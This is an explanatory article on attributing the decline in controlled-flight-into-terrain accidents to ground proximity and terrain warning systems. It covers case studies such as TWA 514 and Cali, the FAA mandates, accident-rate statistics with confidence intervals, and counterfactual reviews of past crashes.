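# Crediting the decline in aviation accidents to terrain warning and other specific technologies

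## Terrain accidents and the warning systems built to prevent them

Controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) is an accident in which an airworthy aircraft, under its crew's control, unintentionally hits the ground, water or an obstacle. The crew do not know how close the ground is, or find out too late. *Boeing 757-223*, a study of one such crash by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reports that more than 9,000 people worldwide have died in CFIT accidents since airlines began flying jets. These accidents happen most often during approach and landing.

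Airliners now have far fewer terrain accidents per flight than they had in the early 1970s. Much of the credit goes to the ground proximity warning system (GPWS), which US airlines have had to carry since the 1970s, and its successor, the terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS). But training, charts, navigation and air traffic control also changed in the same decades. Working out how much of the decline is due to the warning systems first requires knowing what they do and when aircraft got them.

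### TWA 514

Trans World Airlines Flight 514 is a typical case. On 1 December 1974, the Boeing 727 was flying from Columbus, Ohio, to Washington National Airport with 92 people aboard when the crew learned that high crosswinds had stopped landings there. The captain and the airline's dispatcher agreed to divert to Dulles, also near Washington. These details come from *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents.

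A controller cleared the flight for its approach while it was still 44 miles from the airport, on an unpublished route without clear minimum altitudes. The approach chart gave a minimum of 1,800 feet, but only for a segment nearer the airport. The pilots discussed this and noticed that another minimum applied as far as Round Hill, a navigation point, but the captain decided that the clearance let them descend to the approach altitude. They descended through cloud and rough air and leveled off with the altimeter showing about 1,750 feet. The aircraft hit the west slope of Mount Weather at about 1,670 feet, some 25 nautical miles from Dulles, killing everyone aboard. Its radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly below, had a warning horn that sounded, stopped, and sounded again just before the impact.

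The NTSB named the crew's premature descent as the probable cause, and traced it to unclear air traffic control procedures that left pilots and controllers with different ideas of each other's responsibilities. The board also faulted the approach chart, and criticized the FAA for knowing about the confusion over terminology for several years without resolving it. It sent the FAA 14 recommendations. One crash therefore gave the agency reasons to change controllers' wording, pilots' charts and cockpit equipment at about the same time, which is a large part of why it is hard to determine how much each change contributed to the later decline in accidents.

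The 727 carried no GPWS. *Breaking the Chain*, an article from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, says the crash finally spurred the FAA to require one. The FAA issued the rule on 18 December 1974, seventeen days after the crash. The crash may well have sped up the rule, but seventeen days is very little time to write one from scratch, and the FAA's own history of it, in *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000), starts with studies from the early 1970s and NTSB recommendations. A few airlines had already installed the equipment voluntarily.

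### How GPWS works

Don Bateman, the engineer behind both generations of equipment, started on GPWS in the late 1960s. Its main sensor is the same kind of radio altimeter that set off the horn in the 727. GPWS adds a computer that uses the height readings to work out how fast the gap between aircraft and ground is closing, then checks the result against limits that vary with the phase of flight. The computer also uses the rate of descent, the position of the landing gear and flaps, the deviation from the glideslope (a radio beam that marks the correct descent path to some runways) and, in later models, the airspeed. When the readings cross a limit, a recorded voice sounds in the cockpit. GPWS has five main warning modes.

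| Condition that triggers the warning | Usual voice alert |
|---|---|
| Descent too fast for the height above ground | "Sink rate", then "Pull up" |
| Ground rising toward the aircraft too fast | "Terrain", then "Pull up" |
| Loss of height after takeoff | "Don't sink" |
| Too close to the ground with gear or flaps not set for landing | "Too low", followed by "gear", "flaps" or "terrain" |
| Too far below the glideslope | "Glideslope" |

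Early GPWS units gave fewer distinct messages. In a letter about one accident, NTSB (1979) noted that the aircraft's GPWS had to provide only two, "pull up" and "glideslope". The crew had to work out whether the ground was rising or the aircraft was in the wrong configuration before they could correct the problem.

The main weakness of the design is that the altimeter points straight down, so a mountain ahead does not affect the reading until the aircraft is over its lower slopes. Suppose an airliner is flying level at 240 knots, about 405 feet a second, 1,500 feet above a plain. If the ground ahead rises one foot for every five feet of distance, the aircraft hits it 7,500 feet beyond the foot of the slope, between 18 and 19 seconds after the reading first changes. On a slope of one in two, the interval is a little over 7 seconds, and at a cliff it is zero. The longest possible notice is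 *h*/(*v* × *s*), where *h* is the height above the plain, *v* the speed and *s* the gradient, and the computer needs part of that time to detect the trend. According to AOPA, warning times in service ranged from a few seconds to perhaps 15 to 30.

Protection also depended on the GPWS model. In a crash in the Azores, an early GPWS gave the crew six and a half seconds of warning. NTSB (1992) calculated from the flight path and topography that a model with airspeed in its logic could have started warning as much as 28 seconds before impact. The FAA's technical standard for GPWS did not address airspeed, so two aircraft could both legally count as having GPWS but have very different amounts of protection.

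The other gap is at the end of the flight. A normal landing is a steady descent to the ground with gear and flaps down, so the designers disabled some modes in landing configuration to avoid a warning on every flight. An aircraft that descends just as steadily into a field three miles short of the runway produces much the same readings, and its crew may get no warning unless the runway has a glideslope for the fifth mode to use. Early sets also produced many false warnings, and crews learned to distrust them.

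### What TAWS adds

TAWS compares the aircraft's projected flight path with a digital database of terrain, whereas GPWS infers the shape of the ground from the height directly below. The TAWS computer takes the aircraft's position from satellite navigation or from the flight management system (the computer that stores the route and can steer the autopilot along it), then projects the path forward using track and ground speed. If the path runs into stored terrain, or too close to it, the system alerts the crew while the terrain is still ahead of them.

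The database also includes runways, which deals with the landing problem. The computer can check whether the aircraft is too low for its distance from a runway, even with gear and flaps down. *80 Years of Aviation Safety* (Young, 2025) also describes a map display on which a ridge turns from red to amber to green as the aircraft climbs. A crew who glance at the display may see the problem before any alert sounds. Both the runway check and the display depend on a correct aircraft position and a complete database.

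Bateman's company, now Honeywell, introduced the first product of this kind, enhanced GPWS (EGPWS), in the mid-1990s. The FAA chose the broader name TAWS because it expected other versions to follow. Flight International's rule of thumb was that GPWS gave 15 seconds of warning and the enhanced system gave one minute.

### Cali, 1995

The difference between 15 seconds and a minute of warning drew public attention after the night of 20 December 1995. American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami with 163 people aboard, was running about two hours late into Cali, Colombia, when the controller offered a straight-in approach from the north. The crew accepted and now had to descend quickly. The first officer had the speedbrakes out, which are panels on the wings that steepen a descent.

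The *Cali Accident Report* (1996) by Aeronautica Civil, the Colombian aviation authority, traces the aircraft's wrong turn to a single letter entered in the flight management system. The approach chart labeled the Rozo beacon near the airport "R". One of the pilots entered R and selected the first beacon on the resulting list, which was Romeo, near Bogotá, some 132 miles east-northeast of Cali. The autopilot turned the aircraft toward it. The crew flew east for about a minute before turning back to the right, still descending and unsure where they were, and by then there were mountains between them and the runway.

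At 2141:15 the GPWS sounded "terrain, terrain". The engines began to accelerate within two seconds, and the crew pulled the nose up until the stall warning sounded. The cockpit recording ends at 2141:28, thirteen seconds after the terrain warning. The aircraft struck trees at about 8,900 feet on a ridge about 9,000 feet high, and four passengers survived.

The warning at Cali may have come early enough to save the flight. The GPWS worked normally and the crew reacted at once, but neither pilot noticed that the speedbrakes were still extended. An initial performance study, which Aeronautica Civil cites, found that if the crew had retracted them one second into the escape maneuver, the aircraft could have been 150 feet above the point of impact and still climbing, and "may well have cleared the trees". With perfect control of the nose angle as well, it could have been 300 feet above. But the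 investigators could not feed the recorded flight data directly into the simulators, and neither they nor Boeing could determine whether the aircraft would have cleared the terrain. The airline's escape procedure did not mention speedbrakes. If the optimistic estimate is right, adding a line about them might have saved the flight with the old equipment. Cali also had no approach radar, so the controller could not see the aircraft leave its course, and he had no software to alert him to a dangerous altitude.

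The case for TAWS is still strong here. The one-minute figure is general and not a reconstruction of this flight, but about a minute before impact the crew had just reported by radio that they were at 10,000 feet. That was roughly 1,000 feet above the ridge they hit, so just stopping the descent then would have taken them over it.

Aeronautica Civil asked the FAA to encourage terrain displays as part of an early ground proximity warning. In its later *Safety Recommendation* of 16 October 1996, the NTSB asked the FAA to examine how effective the enhanced equipment was and, if it proved effective, to require it on all transport-category aircraft.

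### When aircraft had to carry the equipment

The FAA introduced the requirement in stages, and the stages left some aircraft without protection for years after others had it.

| Date of rule or deadline | Aircraft | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| December 1974 (FAA) | Large turbine-powered aircraft of US airlines; large jets of commuter and charter operators | GPWS |
| June 1978 (FAA) | Smaller commuter and charter jets with 10 or more passenger seats | GPWS or an alternative advisory device |
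| March 1992 (FAA) | All turbine-powered commuter and charter aircraft with 10 or more passenger seats, including turboprops | GPWS |
| March 2000 (FAA), with full compliance by 29 March 2005 | All turbine-powered airliners; other turbine-powered airplanes with 6 or more passenger seats | TAWS |
| 1 January 2007 (ICAO deadline) | Turbine-powered airplanes above 5,700 kg or authorized to carry more than nine passengers | GPWS with a forward-looking function |

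The alternative device of 1978 called out heights routinely, even when there was no danger. Later studies found it inferior to GPWS, which sounds only when there is reason to warn. Anyone who sorts aircraft from those years into "equipped" and "unequipped" has to decide how to classify those with this device. The early rules did not cover turboprops because they were generally believed to regain height quickly and so be less prone to CFIT. The FAA later conceded that investigations of turboprop crashes did not support this belief.

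The 2000 rule defines two classes of TAWS. Airlines, and commuter and charter operators of aircraft with 10 or more seats, need Class A, which keeps the GPWS functions and must include a terrain display. Private operators, and commercial operators of aircraft with six to nine seats, may use the simpler Class B. The last line of the table comes from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for member states, and shows that the rest of the world had a later deadline than the United States.

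### The claim, and the question it raises

In May 2006 the FAA reported on the results to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which US government and industry had founded in 1997 to cut airline fatality risk by 80 percent in ten years. The report, *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)* (Potter, 2006), opens by calling the system "a stunning success". No US-registered airplane with TAWS had ever had a CFIT accident. Unofficially, the FAA's accident investigators knew of no such accident anywhere in the world.

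Potter also put the "safety benefit" at 95 percent or more, which he explained as the share of US airline passengers and crew who were by then flying with TAWS. This figure measures how widely airlines had installed the system, not the share of accidents it prevents.

Other writers rank the causes differently. Young, a retired airline captain writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, attributes the fall in CFIT after 1997 largely to "glass cockpits", meaning electronic displays and the better navigation that came with them, along with advances such as GPWS. AOPA calls EGPWS's contribution undeniable but says it isn't directly responsible for all of the improvement, since the industry also improved training and took other steps against CFIT.

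The credit the device deserves depends on how many accidents would have happened without it, with everything else changing as it did, and even a perfect record cannot establish that. Let *N* be the number of flights made with the device, *r* the CFIT rate on those flights, and *r*\* the rate the same flights would have had without it. The device then prevented *N* × (*r*\* − *r*) accidents. Good records supply *N* and *r*, but nobody can observe *r*\*, because no flight takes place both with and without the device. The whole difficulty of attribution is in estimating *r*\*.

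*N* measures **exposure**, the amount of activity, usually flights, over which one counts accidents. A count of zero means little unless we know the exposure. If the flights made with TAWS up to May 2006 would otherwise have produced one accident on average, there was about a 37 percent chance of seeing none even if the device was useless. With five expected accidents, that chance falls below 1 percent. Potter gave no figure for flights. He was writing less than fourteen months after the US deadline, although some aircraft had carried the system since the 1990s.

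**Equipage** is the share of aircraft, or preferably of flights, that carry a given device. Flights are the better measure because some aircraft fly many times a day while others sit idle. Equipage is also a better guide than the date of a rule to when an effect could have begun, since some airlines had GPWS before 1974 and operators had five years to install TAWS after the 2000 rule. By AOPA's figures, the CFIT rate of large Western-built jets in North America and Western Europe fell about a hundredfold between 1965–1974 and 1995–2002. The second period ended more than two years before the US deadline for installing TAWS, so the deadline itself cannot explain the fall, though voluntary installation and the older GPWS may explain some of it.

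The third idea is the **confounder**, something that affects the accident rate and also differs between the groups or periods being compared, so that its effect can be mistaken for the device's. The easy way to estimate *r*\* is to use the accident rate of the early 1970s, but this credits the device with every other improvement since. Suppose there were ten million flights with the device and no accidents, and the old rate was one accident per million flights. By the easy method, the device prevented ten accidents. But if better training, charts and radar would have halved the rate anyway, it prevented five, and the record of zero accidents can't distinguish between the two cases.

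Comparing operators with and without the device in the same year removes the effect of changes over time but introduces other confounders. An airline that buys terrain warning before it has to may also train its crews better and fly mostly to airports with radar. Comparisons between regions have the same problem. AOPA notes that poorer parts of the world often have weaker air traffic control and less money for both training and equipment.

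## Measuring how far the accident rate fell

Published estimates of the fall in CFIT range from sevenfold to a hundredfold. Don Bateman gave the largest in the early 2000s, when he was Honeywell's chief engineer. According to Flight International's *North America and western Europe's accidents fall*, he told a Flight Safety Foundation seminar that the CFIT risk of large jets registered in North America and western Europe had fallen by a factor of 100 since 1975. The smallest estimate, in ICAO's *Aviation Safety*, is a sevenfold fall since 1998, which ICAO technical officer Ian Knowles took from Airbus's published statistics.

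Three other figures lie in between. *Don Bateman*, Flight Safety Australia's obituary of the engineer, gives rates that amount to a tenfold fall since the 1960s. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), the newest edition of the series Knowles used, gives a 94 percent fall over twenty years. In March 2026, NBAA (2026), the US business aviation association, put the reduction for airlines at 98 percent over two decades.

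Percentages this high are easy to misread. A fall of 94 percent leaves 6 accidents where there were 100, while a fall of 98 percent leaves 2, a third as many.

| Source | Fall | Period | Flights covered | Rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bateman, in Flight International | 100-fold | 1975 to early 2000s | Large jets registered in North America and western Europe | 1 in 93 million flights |
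| NBAA | 50-fold (98%) | Two decades to 2026 | "Airline", with no further definition | Not given |
| Airbus | 17-fold (94%) | 2005 to 2025 | Western-built jets for more than 40 passengers, worldwide; fatal accidents | 1 in 143 million flights |
| Flight Safety Australia | 10-fold | 1960s to 2015 | Scheduled airlines | 1 in 6.7 million departures |
| Knowles, for ICAO | 7-fold | 1998 to 2017 | Western-built jets, worldwide | Not given |

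Bateman's company makes the device, and Airbus sells aircraft that carry it, along with the electronic cockpits to which Airbus gives part of the credit. NBAA sells neither, but it used its number to persuade business operators to take terrain warnings seriously. These interests don't make the figures wrong, but they are a good reason to check whether an outsider could redo the calculations. An outsider could more or less redo Airbus's, since the company lists the aircraft types it includes, defines its accident categories and prints its rates. NBAA gives no source or starting rate, writes of "incidents" rather than accidents, and credits the whole reduction to TAWS, so its figure is best left out of any serious estimate.

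The sevenfold and seventeenfold falls both come from Airbus's series. Airbus now plots a ten-year moving average, so its value for 2005 covers 1996 to 2005 and its value for 2025 covers 2016 to 2025. If the older edition used the same method, its last point still included the crashes of 2008 to 2015, which have since dropped out of the average. Young attributed the sevenfold fall, which followed 1997, largely to glass cockpits. Knowles credited the new generation of aircraft and its warning systems together.

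### Two problems with the hundredfold figure

AOPA's version of the hundredfold fall ends with a rate of one accident in 93 million flights for 1995 to 2002, which probably reflects a single accident. Going by Airbus's traffic totals, all the Western-built jets in the world made roughly 150 million flights in those eight years. Even if the two regions had accounted for all of those flights, that rate would mean fewer than two accidents. The Cali accident happened in December 1995, so a count starting a month later might have included no accidents.

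The other problem is that the rate Flight International printed for the rest of the world, one in 16 million flights, does not fit the other numbers in the article. Bateman counted 53 large commercial aircraft lost to CFIT in the previous 12 years, and his rates imply that nearly all of them came from outside North America and western Europe. Fifty crashes at one per 16 million flights would take 800 million flights in 12 years, while Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) puts all departures by large Western-built jets from 1959 through 2025 at 998 million.

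A misplaced decimal point would explain the mismatch. At one crash per 1.6 million flights, fifty crashes would correspond to 80 million flights, which is believable for 12 years of traffic outside the two regions. The gap between the regions would then have been nearly sixtyfold instead of sixfold.

### Choices that change the size of the fall

The clearest series of annual counts comes from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body. Its *Controlled Flight Into Terrain Accident Analysis Report* (2018) covers jets and turboprops of at least 5,700 kg worldwide and gives rates per million sectors, where a sector is one flight from takeoff to landing.

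| Year | Fatal CFIT accidents | Deaths | Fatal accidents per million sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 8 | 143 | 0.24 |
| 2009 | 3 | 14 | 0.09 |
| 2010 | 6 | 360 | 0.18 |
| 2011 | 9 | 156 | 0.26 |
| 2012 | 6 | 65 | 0.17 |
| 2013 | 4 | 33 | 0.11 |
| 2014 | 4 | 63 | 0.11 |
| 2015 | 1 | 54 | 0.03 |
| 2016 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017 | 1 | 4 | 0.02 |

The measured change depends on which years are compared. The rate fell tenfold from 2008 to 2017 but rose by about a sixth from 2009 to 2014. Comparing the first five years pooled with the last five pooled is safer, and gives a 3.6-fold fall. The start year matters even more for GPWS, because governments tend to act after a bad run of crashes. Knowles traces the device to a high number of CFIT accidents in the late 1960s. Any such run is partly bad luck, so anyone who measures from the worst years credits the remedy with some improvement that would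 have happened anyway.

**Aircraft class.** In the 12 years when CFIT destroyed the 53 large aircraft Bateman counted, it also destroyed 270 smaller turbine aircraft and 360 piston aircraft. Turboprops accounted for 33 of the 47 CFIT accidents, fatal and non-fatal, that IATA counted from 2008 to 2017. Airbus and Boeing leave turboprops out of their accident statistics, and Boeing also excludes jets built in the Soviet Union, its successor states and China, for lack of operating data. A claim about "airliners" based on either series therefore omits the aircraft that hit terrain most often.

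The CFIT rate is better measured per flight than per hour, because CFIT happens mostly near airports and an extra hour of cruise adds little danger. Boeing estimates that landing takes 1 percent of the time on a typical short flight but accounted for 35 percent of fatal accidents of all kinds in 2016–2025, while cruise takes 57 percent of the time and accounted for 10 percent. Flights have also become longer. Boeing's totals for 2025 work out at 2.4 hours per flight, against an average of 2.0 hours for all flights since 1959, so a rate per hour would be about a sixth lower now even if each flight carried the same risk as before.

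Six CFIT accidents killed 360 people in 2010, and nine killed 156 in 2011. Between the two halves of IATA's decade, deaths per sector fell 5.4-fold and fatal accidents only 3.6-fold. Most of that difference comes from how many people happened to be aboard, which terrain warnings don't affect. Accidents are therefore a better count than deaths for judging whether a device works, though deaths matter when judging the harm.

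Knowles illustrates CFIT with an aircraft that descends below the correct path and hits the ground short of the runway. Airbus and IATA put a touchdown close to the runway but off its surface in a separate category, called undershoot. IATA counted 37 undershoots in the ten years it covered, 7 of them fatal. Adding them to the CFIT count would raise fatal accidents from 42 to 49 and all accidents from 47 to 84.

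This choice affects how much credit GPWS gets, because GPWS gives little protection against such crashes. Moving some of them into another category removes failures from the device's record without any change in safety.

### The latest rate

IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) lists one controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) accident in 38.7 million flights, a rate of 0.026 per million, about the same as in 2015 and 2017. On 24 July 2025, an Antonov An-24 turboprop operated by the Russian carrier Angara Airlines hit the ground about 15 km short of its runway, killing 48 people.

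That aircraft was a Soviet-built turboprop, so it does not appear in Airbus's or Boeing's statistics, and neither company lists a CFIT accident for 2025. Airbus's ten-year average is 0.007 fatal CFIT accidents per million flights. Boeing's regional tables list one CFIT accident among 31 fatal accidents in 2016–2025.

Counts of all fatal accidents in 2025 vary just as much. The Flight Safety Foundation has 12, IATA has 8, and Airbus and Boeing have 3 each. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* reports 4, but it covers only scheduled flights. Airbus and Boeing also leave out accidents whose cause investigators have not yet determined, so neither series currently includes the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people.

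According to IATA, investigators had published final reports on only 3 of the 51 accidents in 2025 and 7 of the 54 in 2024, so recent figures may change.

Terrain is no longer a main safety concern in Europe. The key risk areas in the 2025 annual review by EASA, the European aviation regulator, are aircraft upset, airborne collision and collisions on runways, according to AIN's *European Fatal Air Accidents Rise with Traffic Levels* (2025). ICAO still includes CFIT among its five high-risk categories because these accidents, though rare, usually kill many of the people aboard. The only CFIT accident of 2025 caused more than a tenth of the year's deaths in ICAO's count.

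### How much a small count can support

CFIT accidents are now so rare that chance alone can produce large changes in the rate. Suppose a group of airlines has 10 accidents in one decade and 2 in the next, over the same number of flights. The rate ratio (the later rate divided by the earlier one) is 0.2, which looks like a fivefold improvement.

If the true rate had not changed, each of the 12 accidents would have been equally likely to fall in either decade, like 12 tosses of a coin. The chance of 2 or fewer in the second decade would then be 79 in 4,096, or about 2 percent, so there probably was some improvement. Let *p* be the chance that any one of the 12 accidents falls in the second decade. With equal exposure, the rate ratio is *p*/(1 − *p*). Given 2 out of 12, the exact 95 percent interval for *p* is 0.021 to 0.484, which gives an interval for the rate ratio of about 0.02 to 0.94.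 The true rate could therefore have fallen by anywhere from 6 percent to about 98 percent.

The same method works on the real series once it allows for the growth in flights.

| Comparison | Accidents | Estimated fall | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| IATA, 2008–2012 against 2013–2017 | 32, then 10 | 3.6-fold | 1.7-fold to 8.3-fold |
| Airbus, 1996–2005 against 2016–2025 | About 23, then 2 | 17-fold | About 4-fold to 150-fold |

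Airbus publishes rates rather than counts, so the counts in the second row are estimates from its rounded rates and approximate traffic of 200 million and just under 300 million flights. They are accurate enough to show that the rate for the most recent decade is based on two crashes. One more crash would have cut the estimated fall from seventeenfold to about elevenfold.

If the later rate in Bateman's hundredfold fall does rest on one accident, the interval for that rate runs from one accident in several billion flights to one in 17 million. Taking the 1975 rate as exact, the rate then fell at least eighteenfold. That is still a very large fall and, like the other series, it indicates that the decline was real. But the difference between a hundredfold and, say, a fortyfold fall deserves little weight.

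The annual figures are even weaker evidence. We can't tell from the 2025 figure alone whether the CFIT rate has fallen, risen or stayed the same since 2013. One accident in 38.7 million sectors is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.14 per million, which is higher than the rate IATA recorded in 2013.

### Removing the general improvement

Flying became safer in almost every respect over these decades. Comparing controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) with other fatal accidents on the same flights is a simple way to separate out that general improvement. If the CFIT rate fell sevenfold while the rate of other fatal accidents fell threefold, only a factor of 7/3, or about 2.3, is particular to CFIT. Both rates are divided by the same number of flights, so errors in the traffic data don't affect the comparison.

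Airbus's series provides real figures for this calculation. The rate of fatal CFIT accidents fell by 94 percent, or about 17-fold, while the rate for loss of control in flight, the largest category of fatal accident, fell by 72 percent, or about 3.6-fold. Dividing the first fall by the second leaves a factor of about 4.7 that is particular to CFIT.

This factor is much less certain than it looks, because it depends on only four counts. Airbus's rates imply that loss-of-control accidents fell from about 21 to 9, while CFIT accidents fell from about 23 to 2. An approximate 95 percent interval for the factor runs from just under 1 to about 24, so on these figures alone it is just possible that the CFIT rate fell no faster than the loss-of-control rate.

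Loss of control is also an imperfect measure of the general improvement, because it had a technical remedy of its own. Fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers carry the pilots' commands and can stop the aircraft from leaving its safe range of flight, made 59 percent of flights in 2025. Airbus finds that their rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is 91 percent lower than that of the previous generation of jets. If even part of that difference is due to the controls, dividing by 3.6 removes their effect as well as the general improvement, so 4.7 is too low.

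A better comparison would use all fatal accidents except CFIT. Boeing's figures are close to this, and show the overall fatal accident rate falling 60 percent, or 2.5-fold, between 2006–2015 and 2016–2025. But that rate includes CFIT, and Boeing's comparison starts a decade later than Airbus's, so the 2.5 can't simply replace the 3.6.

The correction also introduces a bias in the other direction, because it removes only the effect of improvements that helped all kinds of flying and leaves in the effect of every other measure aimed at terrain. IATA traces the decline in CFIT to GPWS and TAWS, but it lists many other improvements that may have contributed, including pilot training, continuous descents instead of stepped ones, approaches with precise vertical guidance, better approach lighting and the minimum safe altitude warning (MSAW), which alerts controllers to a low aircraft. Most of these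 would reduce CFIT much more than loss of control. The factor of 4.7, whatever its true size, therefore reflects the combined effect of the warning systems and these other improvements.

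## Judging from past accidents what a warning would have prevented

One way to separate the effect of the warning systems from that of other improvements is to go back to individual crashes and judge whether the device would have prevented each one. This is **counterfactual review**, and it has four steps:

1. Choose which accidents to review.
2. Reconstruct the aircraft's path and the terrain along it.
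3. Work out from the device's warning limits when it would have sounded.
4. Judge whether the crew could have recovered in the time left.

The second and third steps are mostly geometry if the records are good. The first and fourth depend on judgment, and most disputes are about them.

### Seventeen crashes into high ground

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Human factors in accidents due to controlled flight into the ground* (1985) started with 350 fatal accidents to aircraft above 5,700 kg between January 1976 and February 1982. Of the 171 involving passenger aircraft, it excluded 45 for lack of information, including all 12 in the Soviet Union and China, and sorted the other 126 by cause. CFIT was the largest cause, with 48 accidents and more than 2,000 deaths.

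They then narrowed the 48 crashes to 26, keeping only those that involved jets or turboprops that should have had GPWS under ICAO's standards or recommendations, and that had no technical fault that might raise doubt about whether the crew had control. Seventeen of the aircraft hit high ground, and nine came down on flat land or water.

Of the 17 aircraft that hit high ground, nine had no GPWS. Two more had it, but their airlines had disabled it so that the aircraft would match others in the fleet that lacked it. Four had a working GPWS, and it was unclear from the records whether the remaining two did.

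That left 11 aircraft known to have had no working GPWS. The Civil Aviation Authority judged that in nine of those crashes GPWS would probably have given a warning that could have saved the aircraft if the crew had responded correctly and in time. It thought GPWS might also have helped a Boeing 727 in Turkey, but the terrain data were too poor to be sure. The eleventh aircraft, a DC-8 in Malaysia, already had its gear and flaps set for landing, which would have switched off the GPWS mode it needed.

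Nine out of 11 is 82 percent. With so few cases, the exact 95 percent interval runs from 48 to 98 percent.

The four aircraft with working GPWS crashed anyway:

| Aircraft and place | Warning before impact | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| DC-10, Antarctica | 6 seconds | Responded promptly and correctly |
| Boeing 727, Tenerife | 27 seconds | Added power but made a level turn |
| DC-9, Corsica | 13 seconds | Stopped the descent but flew level |
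| Fokker F27, Bolivia | Not known | Not known |

The DC-10 was on an Air New Zealand sightseeing flight when it hit Mount Erebus in 1979. Its crew responded correctly to the warning but had too little time to avoid the mountain. Better GPWS equipment was already on the market, and the reviewers thought its longer warning could have saved the flight.

At Tenerife the warning stopped as the aircraft crossed a valley, and it crashed soon afterwards. Climbing at the first warning might have prevented the crash. The reviewers were more confident about Corsica, where one wing clipped the top of a mountain. They judged that the aircraft would have cleared the mountain if it had climbed at the first warning.

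In two of the three crashes with adequate records, the crew had a usable warning and did not climb. Because a review of crashes leaves out crews who responded well and survived, it does not show that crews fail to climb two times out of three.

### The nine crashes on flat ground or water

The reviewers analyzed these crashes separately, and GPWS does much worse in them. Six of the nine aircraft had no GPWS. The reviewers named only one, an F27 in New Zealand, in which it would have given a warning. It would have done so because the crew had tuned the glideslope signal, even though they were not using it. Most of the other approaches had no glideslope.

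The other three aircraft carried GPWS. A Boeing 747 in Korea got a glideslope warning five seconds before impact. On a 727 in the United States, the flight engineer silenced a warning after nine seconds because of a misunderstanding among the crew. The captain had misread his altimeter and thought he could still recover and land. A DC-8 crew approaching Tokyo also received a warning, but the reviewers attributed that crash to the captain's psychological condition.

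Adding the six unequipped aircraft to the 11 that hit high ground lowers the share of crashes in which GPWS would have given a useful warning from 9 of 11, or 82 percent, to at least 10 of 17, or 59 percent. Ten is a minimum because the reviewers gave no clear verdict on some of the flat-ground crashes. The two figures come from the same paper and differ only in which crashes they include.

### The studies behind the 2000 rule

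American regulators also relied on reviews of this kind. The FAA used one from March 1989 when it extended GPWS to turboprops in 1992. For TAWS, it commissioned two 1996 studies from the Volpe Center, a research center of the US Department of Transportation. The studies covered accidents from 1985 to 1995, and according to the FAA's summary, the enhanced system could have prevented 95 to 100 percent of those accidents.

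The larger study covered private and corporate flights. Volpe examined 44 accidents in which turbine aircraft with six or more passenger seats crashed while under control, with all systems working and an unimpaired crew.

| | Accidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents reviewed | 44 | 131 |
| GPWS could have prevented | 33 (75%) | 96 |
| TAWS could have prevented | 42 (95%) | 126 |

Volpe used the most advanced GPWS for this comparison, so the older sets still in service would have done worse. TAWS could have prevented 42 of the 44 accidents if the aircraft had no warning equipment. The relevant figure for an aircraft that already has modern GPWS is smaller, because TAWS could have prevented only nine more accidents, out of the 11 that GPWS would have missed.

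The other study covered airlines and commuter operators and included only nine accidents. The 100 percent figure must come from this study, since the 95 percent figure matches 42 of 44. A result of nine out of nine is compatible with a true share as low as 66 percent.

To estimate the benefit to airlines, the FAA used these judgments to calculate an accident rate. It counted four jet accidents that TAWS would have prevented but current GPWS would not, and divided by 104.7 million flight hours to get 0.038 accidents per million hours. Only one of the four aircraft had current GPWS. The other three had early versions, and Volpe judged that current GPWS would not have prevented those accidents either.

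The FAA called these estimates "true measures of risk reduction" because they considered the effect of TAWS on each accident instead of assuming it would prevent them all. But the calculation counts every accident that TAWS *could* have prevented as one that it *would* have prevented, and does not allow for crews who react late or wrongly. In one passage of the rule, TAWS "could have avoided" 42 of the 44 accidents, and in another it "would have prevented" 95 percent of them. Potter's 2006 report to CAST used "could" again.

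This hardly matters for the decision to require TAWS, but it matters much more for deciding how much credit the device deserves. The FAA put the rule's benefits for airlines at $494 million and its costs at $151 million. If the FAA's other assumptions were right, the benefits would have exceeded the costs even if TAWS prevented only a third of the accidents the FAA counted.

Volpe's explanation of how TAWS would have helped airline crews is also less certain than a warning time, which can be calculated from a flight path. Volpe concluded that most of the benefit would have come from the terrain display, because crews would have noticed the terrain and turned or climbed well before any alert. This assumes that a busy crew would have had the display on, looked at it and understood it. The Aerospace Industries Association objected that crews might not want terrain on the screen all the time,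 and the FAA agreed not to require continuous use.

The FAA made the display optional for smaller aircraft, mainly to save money. It argued that "the display itself does not save lives" and that the alerts do. This argument is hard to reconcile with the Volpe finding the FAA cited when it required displays for airlines.

### What the industry objected to

The FAA received more than 200 comments. Many came from people who would have to pay for the equipment, but some of them found real weaknesses in the studies.

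NBAA reviewed accidents from the same years as Volpe and found only six private or corporate turbine accidents that could have been CFIT, against Volpe's 44. It attributed most of them to other factors, such as botched missed approaches, flying visually into cloud, and deliberate descent below the permitted minimum. The Regional Airline Association thought the airline and commuter cases were better described as approach-and-landing accidents.

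The FAA replied that no accident has a single cause, and that these accidents met its definition of CFIT. It was right about most of them, because a warning can prevent a crash whatever first went wrong, including poor planning or bad weather. But a crew who have chosen to fly low may expect the warning and ignore it. The Civil Aviation Authority had said of the DC-8 in Malaysia, whose crew descended to look for the ground, that probably no warning system would help if a crew decided to do that.

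AOPA pointed out that little was known about the crews' procedures and state of mind, or about whether they would have responded to a warning quickly and accurately enough. The FAA answered AOPA and several others together by defending the CFIT label, which does not address this point. When NBAA argued that TAWS could not have prevented two corporate jet crashes, the FAA simply asserted that the first alert would have given the crews enough time to analyze the situation and correct it, which is what AOPA had questioned.

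Volpe credited nine accidents to TAWS alone. For six of them, it reasoned that having the gear and flaps in the landing position would have disabled the relevant GPWS mode. The Regional Airline Association replied that commuter crews don't select landing flaps until they see the runway, and asked Volpe to complete the geometric analysis for those six. If GPWS would have sounded, the total of 42 stays the same, but some of the credit moves from TAWS to GPWS, the older device. The FAA answered only that the purpose of the study was to evaluate TAWS.

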